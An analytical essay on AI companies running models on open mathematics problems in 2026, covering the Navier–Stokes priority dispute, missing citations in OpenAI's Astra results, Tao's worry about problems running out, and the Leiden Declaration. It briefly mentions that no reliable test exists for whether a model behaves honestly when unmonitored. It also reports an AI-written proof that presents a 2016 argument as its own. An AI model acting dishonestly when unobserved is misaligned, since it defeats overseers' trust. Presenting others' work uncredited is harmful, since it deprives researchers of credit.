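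By contrast, Anthropic had mathematicians who could explain its August result on the zeros of the zeta function and take responsibility for it. But that result also came from a model the public couldn't use, so AGMAI's request covers it too. The argument from understanding supports a narrower demand than a halt, which is that a company should either have someone who understands a proof before publishing it or pay for the work of understanding it. AGMAI asks companies to pay for that work when nobody yet understands a result, and it wants mathematicians rather than the companies to direct it.

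In *Mathematicians need to act*, tasmin, writing as a specialist in percolation theory, raises a related worry about students. tasmin shares the mathematician William Thurston's view that the goal of mathematics is human understanding. Supervisors often have new PhD students extend a known proof to a slightly more general case, which teaches them the techniques of their field. Models are now very good at such problems. tasmin therefore expects the standard for a publishable result to rise until beginners can't reach it, and talented young people to leave because they no longer feel they add anything.

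Stopping private tests would help with only part of this, because students who let AI do their exercises are using public models. But tasmin also describes early-career researchers reacting with despair to each new announcement of an AI result, and many of those results come from private models.

### How good problems could run out

Tao (2026) wrote on September 8 that good open problems are "now being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce. Good problems can be scarce even though anyone can make up infinitely many problems, which Tao compares to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by an ocean. For example, nobody has computed the 10^(10^10)th digit of pi, but there is no reason to think that doing so would teach anyone anything. A good problem is connected to other questions and is neither too easy nor hopeless with existing techniques.

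To find such a problem, mathematicians need a sense of what is hard. Later in the same thread, Tao argued that AI tools have "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas. If a model can solve nearly every question in an area, people can no longer use difficulty to judge which questions are promising. Mathematicians could turn to the problems that AI can't solve, but they don't know which those are, because the technology changes quickly and the companies don't disclose their failures or how they reached their solutions.

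Two days later, Tao described what mathematicians lose when a model goes straight for the answer. People who work on a problem slowly tend to play with it, and along the way they learn lessons, find collaborators and notice new problems. A model has no incentive to take what Tao calls "the slow, whimsical path".

In this argument, mathematics has a stock of good problems that shrinks when one is solved and grows when people find new ones while working on the old ones. Tao thinks AI speeds up the solving of old problems and slows down the discovery of new ones.

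The first half is hard to dispute after OpenAI's mass release in October. The second half is less certain, because an AI proof can also raise new questions, as the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis did within weeks. But that is one example, and nobody has counted how many good problems AI results have created or used up. Tao's worry is about whether problems are used up faster than they are created, so a few follow-up papers don't refute it.

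Companies could also address Tao's complaint about undisclosed failures without a halt, by publishing lists of the problems their models have tried and failed to solve. Mathematicians would then have a much better idea of where to look.

### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

Mathematicians had been trying to set terms for AI since well before AGMAI existed. In the autumn of 2025, about 60 researchers and policymakers met at Leiden University in the Netherlands. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, participants then went through what one of them called a "long, arduous process" to agree on 11 pages. They released the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* in June 2026. Its main principles are about how people should use AI:

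- Researchers should disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work, and take responsibility for the correctness of their results, a duty that the London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also lists.
- Every paper should go through peer review, because AI proofs can contain subtle errors that are hard to spot.
- Mathematicians "have a choice about whether and how to adopt artificial intelligence" in their research, in the wording that Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes.
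- Public funding and legal resources should help universities keep up with companies, and governments should regulate the AI industry.

The funding principle partly reflects a concern about who picks the problems. Mathematicians choose questions that might lead to new techniques, while a company may prefer questions that show off its model but matter little to the field. Independent funding would let mathematicians keep some say over the field's direction.

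These principles would regulate AI mathematics rather than stop it, and critics object to them from both sides. tasmin thinks the declaration "does not go far enough" and wants mathematicians to refuse collectively to work with AI companies for the foreseeable future. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, argues that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values.

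The International Mathematical Union, the leading global organization in the field, planned to endorse the declaration when it came out. That plan is a significant sign of support for disclosure, attribution and independent funding, but it isn't evidence of support for a halt, because it came three months before AGMAI's request.

### Asking for access instead

IMA's announcement of the declaration, *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, asks what happens when a proof comes from a proprietary model "that academic researchers cannot access". In an approving summary of AGMAI's advice, Capucci (2026) wrote that companies would help mathematics more "if they just gave equitable access to frontier models to all mathematicians". In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, tasmin points out that mathematicians who can't use frontier models are at a disadvantage to those who can.

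Demanding access to private models is very different from demanding that companies stop testing them on open problems. Models would solve fewer problems if the tests stopped, but would probably solve more if every mathematician had the strongest ones. With that access, mathematicians would choose the problems, and they could question a model about its proof and see where it fails. A company could meet both demands by releasing a model before trying it on open problems. If it instead stopped its tests and kept the model private, other scientists would be no better equipped than before.

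Equal access, the alternative AGMAI prefers, would not relieve the shortage of good problems that worries Tao. It might make the shortage worse, because thousands of people with a strong model could use up good problems faster than one company's staff. Anyone who accepts Tao's argument therefore has a reason to be wary of equal access, even though people who mainly object to companies controlling the tools have a reason to welcome it.

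Mathematicians who have permission to use a model must also be able to afford to run it. According to tasmin, the ten results that OpenAI announced with Astra cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, which many mathematics departments could pay. The $10 million that OpenAI let a team spend on a single proof is far beyond their budgets. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Leiden workshop, recommends building infrastructure for academics, which would reduce the dependence on companies. A model that is good enough at mathematics might also find attacks on encryption, so a company would need safeguards before giving everyone access.

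### Replies from other mathematicians

Leading mathematicians disagree about all of this, even within AGMAI. Hairer signed the medallists' declaration, but Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports "little consensus" among working mathematicians, one of whom wrote of a "profound spiritual crisis". But in *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) found the responses on mathematics blogs generally positive and encouraging, although everyone there expects their daily work to change.

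The disagreement is partly about what AI proofs contain. The medallists fear a flood of bare answers. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Amit Sahai (2026) reports that the systems he has worked with "are already producing beautiful new ideas", beyond calculations and arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. If Sahai is right, AI proofs give mathematicians new ideas to study, and the field will need more people to study them. That weakens the case for stopping but strengthens AGMAI's demand that companies pay for this work.

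M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose reply Proofs and Prompts published, also blames the profession, arguing that universities have rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce for decades, so it is strange for them to complain when machines produce results efficiently. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) suggests giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have traditionally earned. This seems like a good idea whether or not companies stop these tests. If a proof no longer shows that somebody understands the subject, the field can reward the understanding directly. But universities change their hiring and promotion rules slowly, and the companies are releasing hundreds of results in a month.

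People can also still learn from a solved problem. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with Gowers's attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. Gowers started with the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and took the differences between them, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. Gowers found that the same process works for any power n and always ends in the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Euler had proved the theorem for cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers didn't know that and learned a lot anyway. However, a solved problem no longer offers the chance to be first, which is a large part of what draws researchers to famous problems.

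Perhaps some problems exist just to be solved. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, notes that mathematicians themselves drew up the list of seven Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for each solution. The medallists published their declaration just after AI had solved one of the seven, and Gans thinks that week should have been one of the most exciting in mathematics. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind compares such problems to finding a ship's longitude, which once took enormous effort and earned large rewards. GPS now does it without any expertise, and nobody regrets that. Nguyen adds that it would also be a discovery if famous problems turned out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power.

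The medallists can reply that people value a famous problem mainly for the methods its solution will require, whereas sailors wanted to know where they were, whatever the method. The strength of this reply depends on how much people need the answer. tasmin borrows a comparison from Marcel Goh, a PhD student. A doctor would be wrong to refuse an AI tool that made diagnoses faster and more accurate, but an artist might not be wrong to refuse one that finished a week's commission in a day. tasmin thinks most pure mathematicians are more like the artist, but accepts that the comparison may not hold for work with practical uses, such as correcting errors in quantum computers.

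## The case for attempting open problems and publishing the results

People who want AI companies to keep attempting open problems and publishing the results usually give one of three reasons. Solved problems add to science, open problems test a model on questions whose answers it can't have memorized, and companies can use a public success to warn everyone else how far AI has come. All three reasons came up in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result about points in the plane.

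### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance. In a grid of whole-number points, each point has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If you shrink the grid by a factor of five, those twelve neighbours end up at distance 1, and the count rises to nearly 6n for large n. Choosing numbers that are a sum of two squares in more and more ways gives

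n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs,

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this is only slightly better than a multiple of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

An unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. It found that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of n, n points can be arranged so that at least n^(1+δ) pairs are exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) credits the mathematician Will Sawin with showing that δ can be 0.014.

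The model started from Erdős's own idea, a grid whose points can be written as numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. It replaced these numbers with larger number systems that contain many more elements of size exactly 1. A known theorem guarantees infinitely many suitable systems. Each one produces a grid in many dimensions, which the proof projects onto the plane while keeping the unit distances.

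The paper has no human author, although the blog Computational Complexity (2026) names the OpenAI staff who ran the model and checked the proof. Nine outside mathematicians then simplified the argument and commented on it. Alon, Bloom and colleagues also discuss why people had missed the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, thinks a human would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, see promise in other number systems, and know the right part of number theory. Hardly anyone met all four conditions. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but never about disproving the conjecture.

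### What science gains

Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof taught mathematicians anything new about the problem. The proof showed that number theory is more useful for this kind of geometry than people suspected. But it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture probably would have done.

Other mathematicians quickly built on the result. By August, OpenAI had listed five papers that followed from it. One of them shows that another well-known conjecture, about sums and products, is false for the real numbers. In July, Tao explained the new constructions in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on the blog What's new. This follow-up work is better evidence of a gain to science than any announcement, because the people writing these papers had no product to sell.

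Some mathematicians also admired the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says that one of them had seemed like "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems "deeply creative". Both used one of Sauer's favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. These are first impressions, written within three days of the release, but Sauer at least was judging a method they knew well.

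The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He still expects some practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas in all 372 papers. Understanding them all would take a lot of work, and the Fields medallists worry that nobody will have time for it.

Aaronson also mocks a line from the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026): "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." He asks readers to imagine the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy saying that to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who had sent him a letter full of strange new formulas. Aaronson is right that nobody needs an invitation to prove a theorem, but the comparison ignores volume, since Hardy received one letter rather than 372 papers at once.

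Once a company has a result, the case for publishing it is very strong, and even AGMAI agrees. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced three more results on October 26 and said it had handed them to expert "shepherds" to complete. AGMAI replied that the formal proofs were finished, so there was "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further" (quoted by Mastodon user theHigherGeometer, 2026).

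Three days later, Sam Altman said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* that "we should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI's science blitz*. But Huxiu reported that he said in the same interview that OpenAI had unpublished results and was still working out how to handle them. On this point, OpenAI's critics wanted it to publish faster.

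The argument for attempting the problems is weaker. A company could release a model before trying it on open problems, and science would get many of the same results a few months later. OpenAI answered in October that it has to keep testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to build better tools for scientists, and that it was working to release the model behind the October results. Building better tools is a good reason to test a model on some open problems, but a much less convincing reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

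### A test without an answer key

Language models learn from text that may include a test's questions and answers, so a high score might reflect memory more than reasoning. A model can't have memorized the answer to an open problem, because nobody has published one. OpenAI says mathematics is a particularly clear test of reasoning because the problems are precise, people can check the proofs, and a long argument fails if any part of it is wrong.

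A problem on a list of open problems may already have a published solution that the list's owner hasn't seen. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published, and Weil deleted the post, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The unit-distance problem was a much safer choice. Noga Alon thinks that every mathematician in the field had thought about it, so somebody would almost certainly have known of a solution if one existed.

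Companies can also rule out memorization without using open problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on ten research-level problems whose authors had already solved them. A model can't have memorized the solutions if the authors keep them private until the attempts are in. This kind of test doesn't use up the good open problems that Tao worries about. But experts have to write new questions for every round, and the test can't show whether a model can solve problems that those experts haven't solved. Open problems don't have this limit, which is the best reason for using them now that models solve problems that specialists could not.

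### Abilities that nobody had looked for

Days after OpenAI's announcement in May, Anthropic employees said that their model Claude Mythos could also disprove the conjecture. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* quotes Anthropic engineer Sholto Douglas, who described a "cute, simple proof" and called it a sign of "serious overhang". An *overhang* is the gap between what a model can already do and what anyone has used it for.

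Anthropic's team gave the problem to several copies of Mythos, which worked on it separately. One copy then summarized their ideas for further copies, which also worked independently. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, though it reportedly also found OpenAI's solution. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who had helped check the original proof, thought Anthropic's result was "a bit worse".

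If Mythos could disprove the conjecture at the end of May, it could probably have done so a few weeks earlier, and nobody would have known. However, the Anthropic staff running it already knew that the conjecture was false. In *Remarks*, Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to find it. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample, which Gowers considers unusually valuable because almost everybody believed the conjecture. The staff had that hint, whether or not they passed it on to Mythos, and they also knew that this problem, out of hundreds, was worth the effort. So the repetition is good evidence that Mythos could find a disproof, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would have found one without OpenAI.

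A model's abilities also depend partly on how well its users organize its work and how much they are willing to spend on computing. Anthropic's August run on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, made no progress until an employee told the model to try again. After checking the unit-distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing.

If a company restricts attempts at open problems, its model still has whatever ability it had to solve them. The company doesn't find out about that ability, so it can't disclose it or prepare for it. The first person to discover what the model can do might be a customer, or someone who has stolen the model. This seems to be the strongest argument for continuing to attempt open problems. A company wouldn't need to try all of them, because a varied sample would give a rough idea of what the model can do.

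### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning

When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, it wrote that "it is important to inform the world about the pace of AI progress". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, makes a much stronger version of this argument. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that, over three decades, people had named the hypothesis in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

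Naming a problem in advance matters because people can always decide afterwards that it was easier than it looked. Gowers did something like this in May. He at first thought that the model had proved the unit-distance conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because a computer might find one by trying lots of things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. But he also predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that people would "find hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

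The Riemann hypothesis was solved six months later. Yudkowsky's post doesn't list who had named it as a warning sign, but forecasts suggest that people thought it was far off. As recently as July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one in 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

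Yudkowsky then argues that the methods behind the proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. You can't build a bomb with it yet, but the same process could soon enrich it further.

Computers can check a formal proof quickly and reliably. A company can therefore have a model produce many attempts, keep the ones that pass, and train the next model on them. The same method should work wherever answers can be checked this easily, such as by running tests on software or by seeing whether an attack on a cipher recovers the key. It works much less well when checking an answer takes years, as with the long-term safety of a drug, or when people disagree about what a good answer is. Success in mathematics is little evidence of how well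 a model will do on those tasks, and Yudkowsky's claim doesn't cover them.

AI research is somewhere in between. Researchers can quickly measure whether a change helps a small model learn faster, but finding out whether it also helps a very large model costs far more. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a model will behave honestly when it detects no monitoring. If Yudkowsky is right about the methods, AI will speed up the measurable parts of AI research first, and much of the work on safety will lag behind. So the warning is serious even if success in mathematics carries over to only some other fields.

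Some evidence suggests that it does carry over. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was a general-purpose one that OpenAI hadn't trained specifically for mathematics. Altman said that the Navier–Stokes run taught OpenAI how to organize teams of agents, including how many copies to use, how long each should work, and whether to use the smartest model or the next one down. Those lessons could apply to any large task. OpenAI also expects its models to play a serious role in "most importantly AI research itself". Axios reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown told a summit in August that models could become "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields within 12 months. These two predictions come from companies that sell the models, so they deserve less weight.

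The public noticed the warning but may have overreacted. Within about a week, the probability on prediction markets that someone would settle the P versus NP question before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought this jump was too big, but that 5% had been too low.

### Are the announcements marketing?

Michael Harris, a mathematician who has written critically about AI in mathematics, was unimpressed by the unit-distance news. In *About that Erdős problem*, a post on his blog Silicon Reckoner, he points out that the news came in a week when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. He also quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who said that few markets are "smaller and less lucrative than professional academic mathematics". If so, OpenAI was presumably trying to impress people outside mathematics.

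Other critics have made similar points. AHM called the October release "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship. AGMAI wrote that OpenAI had no scientific reason to delay its next results, implying that the company might have other reasons. Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit-distance proof, asked whether the researchers whose papers the model had drawn on expected a company to use their work for headline results with "potentially significant ensuing financial implications".

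OpenAI and its critics both think that its announcements of mathematical results mainly advertise a more general ability. The company wrote in May that "the takeaway is bigger than this particular result", because a model that can hold a complicated argument together would also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. Publicity very likely played a part in the announcements, but they can still be accurate, and the company's motives don't affect whether a proof is correct.

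The motive matters more for what a company leaves out. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warned that the May result didn't show how often AI had claimed to prove something and been wrong. OpenAI partly addressed this in October by publishing, along with the proofs, statistics on how many problems it had attempted, estimates of the computing it had used, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. A company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to publish these.

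Altman's reply to mathematicians that month mostly addressed a different complaint, the disruption to their work. Landymore reported that Altman said the world deserves to understand the universe, then added, "But I do have empathy for the method." According to Huxiu, Altman also recognized that much of a scientist's sense of achievement comes from making discoveries personally. These remarks don't answer the charge of marketing, but Altman came closer to answering it when discussing AI's hacking skills. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, a transcript published by Cheeky Pint (2026), Altman imagines the public asking, "who asked for this? Why are you doing this?" and admits that the industry has not done a great job of explaining why the risks are worth it. AHM said something very similar about mathematics.

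### Commercial reasons to hold back

Companies also have business reasons to leave open problems alone or keep the answers private. The only one a company has openly discussed is the cost of computing. John Collison, the podcast's host, suggested to Altman that OpenAI would have to rein in its researchers once a breakthrough cost $100 million or $1 billion. Altman didn't name a limit. He said OpenAI had once deliberately let researchers spend on mathematics without a limit for a week, because it couldn't learn how far the method went without trying. He also bet that OpenAI could repeat the Navier–Stokes proof a year later for a hundredth of the cost.

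Most problems cost far less to attempt. The average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product that anyone can pay for. Cost might therefore stop a company from running its largest campaigns, but it would be a poor explanation for a general rule against attempting open problems.

A second possible reason for avoiding open problems is that rivals learn what is possible from a published result. This is a reasonable inference, but no company is known to have given it as a reason. Anthropic repeated the unit-distance result within days. Levent Alpöge's timeline of the work that led to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends at Anthropic on November 16. Science is supposed to work like this, but OpenAI's investors probably didn't intend to help a rival. According to Huxiu,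 however, Altman said that AI companies must avoid holding technology back until a huge gap in capability builds up.

The claim that companies limit this use because they fear embarrassment is also an inference. Weil's deleted post shows how a company can look foolish by announcing a discovery that someone else had already made. OpenAI responded with more checking rather than fewer attempts, and had outside mathematicians examine the unit-distance proof before it announced the result. Formal proofs reduce the risk of publishing a mistake, but they wouldn't have helped Weil, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the result is new.

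## Whether company campaigns damage credit and open research

Mathematicians care a lot about *priority*, the recognition for having found a result first, because jobs and prizes depend on it. Credit is also their reward for publishing their methods, which anyone may then use.

Between August and October 2026, OpenAI's work on open problems led to complaints about missing citations, a race that started with a rumour, and a release too large for anyone to check quickly. Critics say such campaigns deprive earlier researchers of credit and will lead mathematicians to keep their ideas to themselves. There is good evidence for some of the harm to credit, but very little so far that mathematicians are becoming more secretive.

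### The Navier–Stokes problem and the people working on it

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. Write u for the fluid's velocity, p for its pressure, ν for its viscosity (internal friction) and f for any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. For a fluid with a constant density of 1, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇·u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

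A solution *blows up* if it starts smoothly but the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a Millennium Prize for settling whether it happens. A mathematician can win either by proving that solutions with no outside force never blow up (versions A and B of the official problem) or by finding one that does, possibly with a smooth outside force (versions C and D).

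In a 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to construct blow-ups by pure analysis, when most of the field relied on computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that he and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba, combine an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a new solution that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough. By 2023 the pair had a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. Winning the prize required a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force.

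Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge took up this method as a personal project. They used Claude and also Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, into which they put their drafts. After most of a year of slow progress, they had a breakthrough in August. The two sides' accounts give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge find a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
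| August 22 | They verify the proof in Lean |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and starts its own attempt |
| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes its Lean check and discusses credit with Buckmaster |
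| September 7 | Buckmaster posts the Euler result and a complaint just before midnight |
| September 8 | OpenAI announces its solution about 12 hours later |

The rumour was false. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem and believed they had found a blow-up for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but they had not solved any Millennium Prize problem.

### OpenAI's 88 hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a campaign to solve all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Separate groups of agents worked on the versions of Navier–Stokes that call for a proof and on those that call for a blow-up. OpenAI also gave the agents some "easier" problems. On one, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. Such a blow-up is generally harder to find than one with a smooth force,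 like Buckmaster and Alpöge's, because a force of zero counts as smooth.

OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with other groups, and switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on the Lean version.

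Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion output tokens, nearly 10,000 times as many as Anthropic's August run on the Riemann hypothesis. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of them. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, while Live Science reports that the company said a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million. These figures are compatible, since the first is OpenAI's cost and the second is what it would charge. Willison (2026) also arrived at $15 million by applying GPT-6 Astra's public price to all 300 billion tokens. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, so few university mathematicians could afford to compete.

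Buckmaster says that OpenAI first described the run as needing very little human input, and that he learned during a call that a whole team had worked on it. OpenAI's published account supports him on this point. In it, OpenAI says its staff chose which problem to pursue and moved ideas between groups.

### What OpenAI knew about the rival work

Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing the rumour. They disagree about whether anything more than a rumour reached the company.

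Buckmaster grew suspicious when he learned that OpenAI's blow-up used a smooth force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck acknowledges that the Navier–Stokes solution used a method similar to the pair's, but says OpenAI solved the Euler problem by totally different means. He also denies that their work influenced the company: "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models."

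The similarity in method is weak evidence of copying. The official problem includes the versions with a force, so anyone who tries every version will try those. OpenAI's agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. The agents' Euler result went beyond anything Buckmaster and Alpöge had, so the agents can't have copied it from them.

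Even a rumour can reveal something about method. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that somebody had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. A manager who knew two people had succeeded with a smooth force would have good reason to put more agents on versions C and D. Nobody has published evidence that this happened, and OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release.

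OpenAI wrote that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It added that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it said this was unlikely. De-identified data leaves out the details that reveal whose it is. Removing those details protects a customer's privacy, but a mathematical idea is just as useful to a competitor without them.

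The dates allow for this, because the pair had a verified proof six days before OpenAI began training the new model. But for their work to have helped the model, OpenAI would have had to train on very recent sessions, and the model would have had to learn something useful from a handful of drafts among an enormous amount of other text. Buckmaster has said that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

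### The offers about credit

OpenAI says it contacted the pair on September 6, believing they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered to release the results at the same time and recognize their priority in a joint announcement. It also offered to show them all its prompts and, later, the proof.

Buckmaster describes two proposals. In one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledging that OpenAI's model had found it. He declined both. Willison writes that OpenAI would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. The Next Web warns that these claims about private conversations come from one participant, that OpenAI disputes his account, and that no independent account has emerged.

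If Buckmaster's account is right, the second proposal, to drop only Alpöge as an author, is hard to defend on academic grounds, though it would have made sense as a business decision. Authors are supposed to be the people who did the work. The pair had worked together, so either both had contributed enough to be authors or neither had.

The accounts also differ about when the two sides first made contact. Buckmaster says he wrote to OpenAI on September 3, two days before its agents finished, and that OpenAI replied by asking for details so the two sides could avoid competing. He asked to talk the following week. In OpenAI's published account, which doesn't mention this exchange, contact began on September 6.

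The two sides have mostly settled the question of priority, at least in public. OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a smooth force, claims Navier–Stokes for itself, and says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. But both results depended on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves."

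Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's loss may be the clearest harm to credit in the episode, even if nobody broke a rule. They published a promising method and kept working on it. Two teams with AI models then used the method to go further, one of them in under four days. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa can still be cited for the idea, but they lost the chance to finish the work themselves. Human rivals could always do this too, but far more slowly, which gave the inventor of a method a head start.

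Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the 25 Fields medallists published their declaration. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) describes it as a criticism of companies that put competitive speed ahead of checking, attribution and passing on understanding. Buckmaster thought people should pay more attention to what the models could now do. Scientific American quotes his hope that the companies would set aside their "petty posturing".

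### Missing citations in Astra's results

A month before the Navier–Stokes dispute, mathematicians complained about the ten results OpenAI announced at the start of August. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, experts who read the nearly 250-page paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

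One result is about how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Astra's proof improves the best estimate, but it depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016. The proof presents that argument as its own. The other result shows that some groups are not *sofic*, which roughly means that simpler groups can't approximate them well. Its main step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, praised the result as "creative and at the same time elementary".

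OpenAI's original announcement also said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies group theory at Cambridge, argued that the two earlier papers showed people had not been stuck on soficity. OpenAI corrected the wording, and its page now calls the problems only "long-standing". The company also promised small updates to the paper and said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

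The headline attributes the charge of misconduct to "experts", but in the article only Miller makes it. US government rules for research it funds define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and plagiarism includes using another person's ideas without proper credit. The person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest mistakes don't count. These rules probably don't apply to OpenAI's project, but they are a useful standard.

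By that standard, the missing credit to Miller could count as plagiarism, but there is no good evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew. Miller called the behaviour deliberate and "completely systematic". Two cases out of ten are too few to show that, and Fournier-Facio, who was also very critical, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in their paper. He blamed a "big PR machine" and the desire to sound impressive. A model can reproduce an argument from a paper without citing it, and staff who don't specialize in that area might not notice. Human authors also miss references and usually add them in a revised version.

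"Inadequate attribution" therefore describes the August paper better than "misconduct". "Misconduct" would fit better if the omissions kept happening, because a company that knows its models leave out sources and publishes their work anyway is being reckless. In its statement accompanying the October release, OpenAI committed to improving the citations in future releases, so it evidently knew that the ones it was publishing still needed work.

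### Complaints about withholding, then about releasing

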